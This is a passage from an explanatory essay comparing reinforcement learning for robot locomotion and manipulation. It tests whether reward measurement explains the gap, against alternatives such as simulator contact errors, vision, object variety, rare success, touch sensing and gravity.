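| 4 | In varied, representative real-world conditions |
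| 5 | In commercial products |

Papers on locomotion and on manipulation both range from level 1 to level 4. The clearest difference is in products. Three makers of four-legged robots had reported using reinforcement learning in their controllers. For manipulation, the survey found many impressive demonstrations but few deployments, most of them systems that reportedly pick items in warehouses. Assigning the levels involves some judgement, because many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

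Manipulation did best on tasks that designers could list in advance, such as grasping, assembly and turning an object in the hand. Designers can write the rewards for these tasks before training starts. Picking up and placing arbitrary objects in open surroundings went less well. This fits the reward explanation, but easier simulation could also explain it, because designers who know the tasks in advance also know which objects to build in the simulator.

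The survey's appendix classifies each paper by method. Counting its entries gives the following picture (locomotion here includes some flying robots).

| | Locomotion, 41 papers | Manipulation, 39 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation, then ran on the robot unchanged | 36 | 15 |
| Used no simulator | 2 | At least 21 |
| Used a dense reward | 40 | 26 |
| Policy needed no images or laser scans | 32 | 11 |

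Locomotion researchers nearly always trained in simulation, while more than half of the manipulation papers did without a simulator altogether.

In 2024, two-legged walking was well behind four-legged walking. By late 2026, humanoids trained in simulation could sprint and turn cartwheels. Robots could also lift totes and assemble boxes reliably after practising on hardware, and GPT-6 Astra could do simple tabletop tasks it had not been trained on. The gap between locomotion and manipulation has narrowed but not closed. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots, but calls dexterous handling "not fully addressed". *Sumo* (2026) reports that successful manipulation in the real world had so far come from demonstrations.

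### The argument, premise by premise

The reward explanation can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that tracks the goal.
2. On a robot, sensors have to supply that reward.
3. For walking, sensors can supply it easily.
4. For manipulation, they usually can't.
5. Therefore locomotion succeeded and manipulation lagged.

The boat race and the short-circuited shower robot make it hard to dispute that a reward must track the goal. But the reward need not contain much information. *AlphaNIST*'s simulated arm learned 20 assembly tasks from a reward for success alone. A good reward also isn't enough on its own. *Position*, a paper on environment shaping by Park, Margolis and Agrawal, used the language-model system Eureka to design parts of a simulated walking task. When Eureka wrote only the reward, the robot scored 0.99, slightly better than the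 0.97 it scored with a human design. When Eureka also had to choose the policy's inputs, the score fell to 0.20.

The main objection is that sensors have to supply the reward only if the robot learns on hardware. In 36 of the 41 locomotion papers, the policy learned entirely in simulation and no program on the robot computed a reward. The ease of measuring walking speed therefore can't explain most of that success. Simulation also removes the measurement problem for manipulation, yet manipulation still lagged. Lum and colleagues' simulated arm received an exact reward but did not complete its assembly task once in 24 hours of training.

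Difficulty measuring reward may still have slowed manipulation down. Perhaps simulation worked badly for manipulation, so researchers had to train on physical robots, where they had trouble detecting success. The survey's tables fit this account. About half of the manipulation papers that used no simulator relied on a sparse reward, compared with 3 of the 15 whose policies went straight from simulation to the robot. A simulator can provide a distance at every step, whereas a photograph of a bin or a success classifier often provides only a yes or a no. On this account, however, measurement slowed manipulation down only because something else had already made simulation unattractive, and that other cause still needs to be explained.

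Walking speed is fairly easy to measure, at least for a four-legged robot on ordinary ground. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine's robot learned to walk in 20 minutes even though its speed estimate was consistently too low. But researchers made little use of this advantage. Only two of the locomotion papers describe training without a simulator, and Tang and colleagues found that robots trained or refined on hardware worked in a narrower range of conditions than those trained in simulation. Speed is harder to measure on humanoids because estimates based on acceleration drift, and every fall risks damaging the robot.

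Success is hard to measure in tasks involving shirts, screws and cracked eggs, but not in many other manipulation tasks. Robots learned to open doors and fit bottle caps once researchers had added a sensor or fixed the target in place. Grasping supports the reward explanation best, because a robot can check automatically whether it has picked something up, and grasping was among the first learned manipulation skills to reach warehouses. But grasping is also easy to discover by chance. Even the simple routine that the *QT-Opt* robots started with sometimes succeeded, so grasping can't show whether ease of measurement or ease of discovery mattered more.

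Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if walking and manipulation had no other important differences. Two comparisons within locomotion suggest that other factors have large effects.

The reward for walking hardly changed between the 2000s and the rapid progress of the following decade. Kohl and Stone's robot dogs were already learning from a measured walking speed in 2004. A few years later, a US defence research programme called Learning Locomotion gave six teams the same small four-legged robot. Four teams had completed the challenge when the programme ended in 2009, but learning made up only a small part of their software. In *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) credit the later progress to affordable hardware, better simulators and learning algorithms that scale. The new motors used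 low gear ratios, so a robot could control force through the motor current and absorb the shock of each step. Cheap robots such as the Unitree A1 then put this hardware in many laboratories.

The other comparison is between two-legged and four-legged robots. Both get the same command, "move at this speed", and share a reward, so a difference in reward can't explain why the two-legged robots were much less mature in 2024. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to expensive hardware and to a body that falls over after small control errors.

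These comparisons show that a learned skill can lag for years even when its reward is easy to write and measure. They do not refute the reward explanation of the gap between locomotion and manipulation, because the reward could matter for manipulation but not in these cases.

### Contact that a simulator gets wrong

If simulation worked badly for manipulation, contact is probably the reason. A foot usually presses on a broad, rigid surface, while a hand may touch an object at many points, and the object may be soft, slippery or oddly shaped. *Closing the Reality Gap* gives this difference as one of two main reasons why methods for walking do not carry over directly to manipulation. The other is the need to combine touch, joint sensing and vision.

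*Objectives as Policies* (2026) shows the effect without any reinforcement learning. A vision-language model wrote a program that scored possible outcomes, and a planner chose movements by simulating their results. With up to five rounds of feedback, 97.5% of the simulated trials succeeded. The researchers then ran programs that had worked in simulation on a real robot, with the objects in new places, and 32 of 40 runs succeeded. With a 3D-printed cup, the planner predicted a stable grasp, but the cup slipped. The researchers suspect that the model misjudged the friction, and note that their simulator treats every object as rigid.

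A second case comes from *One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026), which trained robot hands in simulation and removed individual reward terms to test their effect. Every resulting policy performed almost perfectly in simulation, but results differed on hardware. Some policies moved the fingers too much. The simulated hand seemed to keep its grip anyway because of errors in the contact model, while the real hand lost its hold and could not recover. Reward terms that looked unnecessary in simulation were needed to keep the policy away from movements that the simulator modeled inaccurately.

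The contact explanation thus predicts that policies will succeed less often on hardware than in simulation, with the largest drop where friction, softness or tight fits matter. The reward explanation predicts no such drop, because the reward was exact throughout training. The nut-threading policy from *A Balanced Data Diet* succeeded far less often on hardware than in simulation, which fits the contact explanation.

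But walking also depends on contact. Hwangbo and colleagues' robot could not take a step until they had modelled its joints accurately, and teams then solved that problem once for each robot. *VIRAL* (2025), a project that trained humanoids to walk and handle objects, argues that modern simulators can already represent cloth, liquids and soft materials. The difficulty is matching the simulation to each cardboard box, garment and oil stain, which may take more effort than collecting real data. Inaccurate contact also can't explain failures inside the simulator, where the policy is trained and tested under the same simulated physics.

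### Seeing the object

A robot can walk on flat ground without a camera. As Ha and colleagues point out, the state in that case includes only the robot itself. A robot usually has to find an object before handling it. By the survey's count, most locomotion policies used neither images nor laser scans, while most manipulation policies needed them.

Simulated images differ from real ones, which adds another way for a policy to fail. *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to pick up an object and put it in a basket, randomly altering the simulated images during training. Without these alterations, the task was easier in simulation, so the simulated success rate was artificially high, and the real robot did worse. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), several comparison methods failed on hardware partly because the robot's hand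 hid the object and the real depth measurements differed from the simulated ones.

Vision makes manipulation slower to learn and harder to transfer to hardware, but removing the need for it still leaves a hard problem. Lum and colleagues' arm had the positions of the parts and still failed when trained from scratch, which is evidence that vision isn't the main reason manipulation is harder to learn than walking. Legged robots have also learned to use cameras and depth sensors on stairs and rough ground.

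The policy and the reward can also both depend on vision. If a camera can't see whether a plug is in its socket, the policy lacks that information and, when the robot is learning on hardware, the learner lacks a reward. An experiment can separate these effects by giving the exact position to only the policy or only the reward. When Zhu and colleagues did this in simulation, using a learned reward and using camera images each slowed learning by a similar amount.

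### Objects vary more than ground

A program can generate slopes, steps and rough patches by changing a few numbers, and the instruction to the robot stays the same on all of them. According to *Sumo*, it is hard to cover every case of manipulation during training because objects vary in size, weight, shape and friction, and people want different things done with them. Its system therefore uses reinforcement learning only for walking. When the robot has to move an object, a planner uses simulation to search for suitable movements at run time.

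If variety explains the gap, a robot should fail when the object changes, even if the task and its reward stay the same. In *One Demonstration, Many Objects*, policies succeeded in 71% of real-world attempts on average across a range of objects, but performance dropped on a box whose lid had a curved lip. The goal was still to open the box, but the lip changed where and how the fingers needed to press.

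This explanation also accounts for the survey's finding about tasks that designers can list in advance, and for the reliability of robots that practise one job in one place. But variety can help, since the *AlphaNIST* policy did better when it practised all its tasks together. Variety is a serious obstacle when a new object is unlike anything in training, or when someone has to build each object by hand.

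### Success that almost never happens by chance

An untrained robot learning to assemble parts may get no useful feedback for a very long time, unlike one learning to walk. If its hand grasps the part in 1 of 50 attempts, lines it up in 1 of 100 grasps and inserts it in 1 of 200 of those cases, it succeeds on average once in a million attempts.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that a progress reward, given for moving the object along the right path, becomes useful only after the hand has made successful contact. Even then, a small change in the hand's motion can abruptly change the object's behaviour. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026), which trains robots to push objects too heavy or too large to grasp, reports that random exploration rarely succeeds with complex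 objects. Its method starts by steering the robot towards useful contact points and gradually withdraws this help.

The cleanest evidence comes from *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, because it held the reward fixed. A simulated arm had to move a ball to a target position using any part of its body, with a reward only for success. The researchers kept the same kind of goals and changed only the states in which training attempts began:

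| Starting states | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Randomly dropped ball | 0.5% |
| States that satisfy the physics of contact and balance | 53% |
| The same, chosen between start and goal and at first close to the goal | 93% |

These are averages over five training runs, and the middle result varied widely between runs. The learning algorithm also mattered, since an older one reached only 7% with the best starting states.

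The reward explanation fails in this case because the arm failed with an exact reward and then succeeded with the same reward. If the explanation were right, an exact reward in simulation would have been enough, or the arm would have needed a better one. A reward that guided the arm perfectly at every step would also have solved the problem, but it would have to contain most of the solution, and the hard part would be writing it rather than measuring it.

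Rare success is therefore the best-supported explanation for why manipulation lagged in simulation. It doesn't explain why a policy that learns the task in simulation then fails on a real robot.

### Touch and fragile hands

Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that robots lack the sense of touch that skilled handling requires. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed the fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

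Brooks also argues that companies training humanoids mainly on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong data. He reasons that speech recognition and image labelling built on decades of technology for recording and transmitting sound and pictures, but nobody has developed a comparable way of recording, transmitting and replaying touch.

Brooks also doubts the hardware. He said nobody had built jointed fingers that were strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Factories still mostly use suction cups or grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, but he has decades of experience building robot arms.

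If this explanation is right, adding touch sensors should improve a policy even if its reward stays the same. The earlier comparison of touch sensors with wrist cameras supports this, since touch helped most on tasks that involved a lot of contact. Hands should also wear out in service however well their policy is trained, and the industrial preference for simple grippers is consistent with that.

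There is also evidence against these explanations. The person with numb fingertips did eventually light the match, though with other sensations intact and a lifetime of practice. *Curriculum Is More Influential Than Haptic Information During Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a simulated hand to handle a ball against gravity, and found that the order of training mattered more than touch information. A 50-gram ball is a much simpler object than a match, so this result may not extend to finer work. Fragile fingers can't explain failures in simulation, where nothing wears out, or the difficulties of arms with ordinary two-fingered grippers.

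Touch sensing also matters partly because of reward, since the same sensor that gives a policy feedback while it tightens a screw could be used to detect when the screw is tight and compute the reward.

### Gravity

Younghyo Park compared hands and legs and observed that gravity brings a walking robot's feet into contact with the ground, while a hand has to create its own contact.

*ManipTrans* (2025), which trains simulated hands to reproduce recorded human movements, uses this difference. It starts training with zero gravity and high friction, so the hands can grip objects firmly while they learn to follow the recording. It then gradually restores both to realistic values. The reward explanation does not account for why turning off gravity should make a task easier to learn, since the simulator can measure the result equally well with or without gravity.

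But gravity can help or hinder either skill, so it is best seen as one reason why useful contact is rare early in manipulation training. Simulation also has another advantage over training on a physical hand, because only a simulator can turn gravity off.

### What remains of the reward explanation

The original argument, that reward estimation explains the gap, does not hold in general because most walking robots never needed a measured reward. A more modest claim still holds, which is that one reward works for most walking, while each manipulation task needs its own reward, scene and measurement.

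*Sumo* describes rewards for legged locomotion as "relatively standardized", while designers must again adjust rewards, train and test on hardware for each new manipulation task. *Circus ANYmal* (2020) shows the difference on one four-legged robot, which learned to turn an object with its legs. The reward for walking depends mostly on speed, but for turning the object, the designers converted the commanded speed into a series of target orientations. They also dropped the usual reward for lifting the feet, because there was no obvious target height, and they had no animal gaits to use as a guide.

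A shared formula can reduce this work. Yin and colleagues used the same five reward terms with the same weights for all their simulated tasks: success, distance from the object to its goal, distance from the gripper to the object, smooth movement, and a penalty for unsafe or impossible states. The exact weights made little difference. But "object" and "goal" meant something different in every task, so a designer had to define them each time, whereas a walking reward needs only a new target speed.

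Omar and Khadiv (2025), in *Learning to Act Through Contact*, went further and described locomotion and manipulation in the same terms. Each command specifies which hand or foot should touch something, where and for how long, and the robot earns rewards for reaching, holding and releasing the contact. With this scheme, a real four-legged robot crossed a gap by placing its feet accurately, and a humanoid learned to lift and turn a box. Unlike the walking policies, the box policy needed the object's position and orientation as an input and a term for them in its reward.

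Setting up the scene and measuring what happens in it also take work. The team has to model the objects, or arrange them on a real table and put them back after each attempt. Even a robot trained in simulation has to locate the objects once it is deployed, and the team has to check whether it succeeded.

The rival explanations help explain how much work each new task takes. Varied objects increase the number of scenes, awkward contact makes each scene harder to model, and rare success means someone has to provide useful starting states or demonstrations. The reward is only one part of this work, and in simulation it is often not the largest.

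The claim has exceptions in both locomotion and manipulation. Climbing onto a high platform is locomotion but needs its own reward, and *AlphaNIST* used one reward rule for all its assembly tasks.
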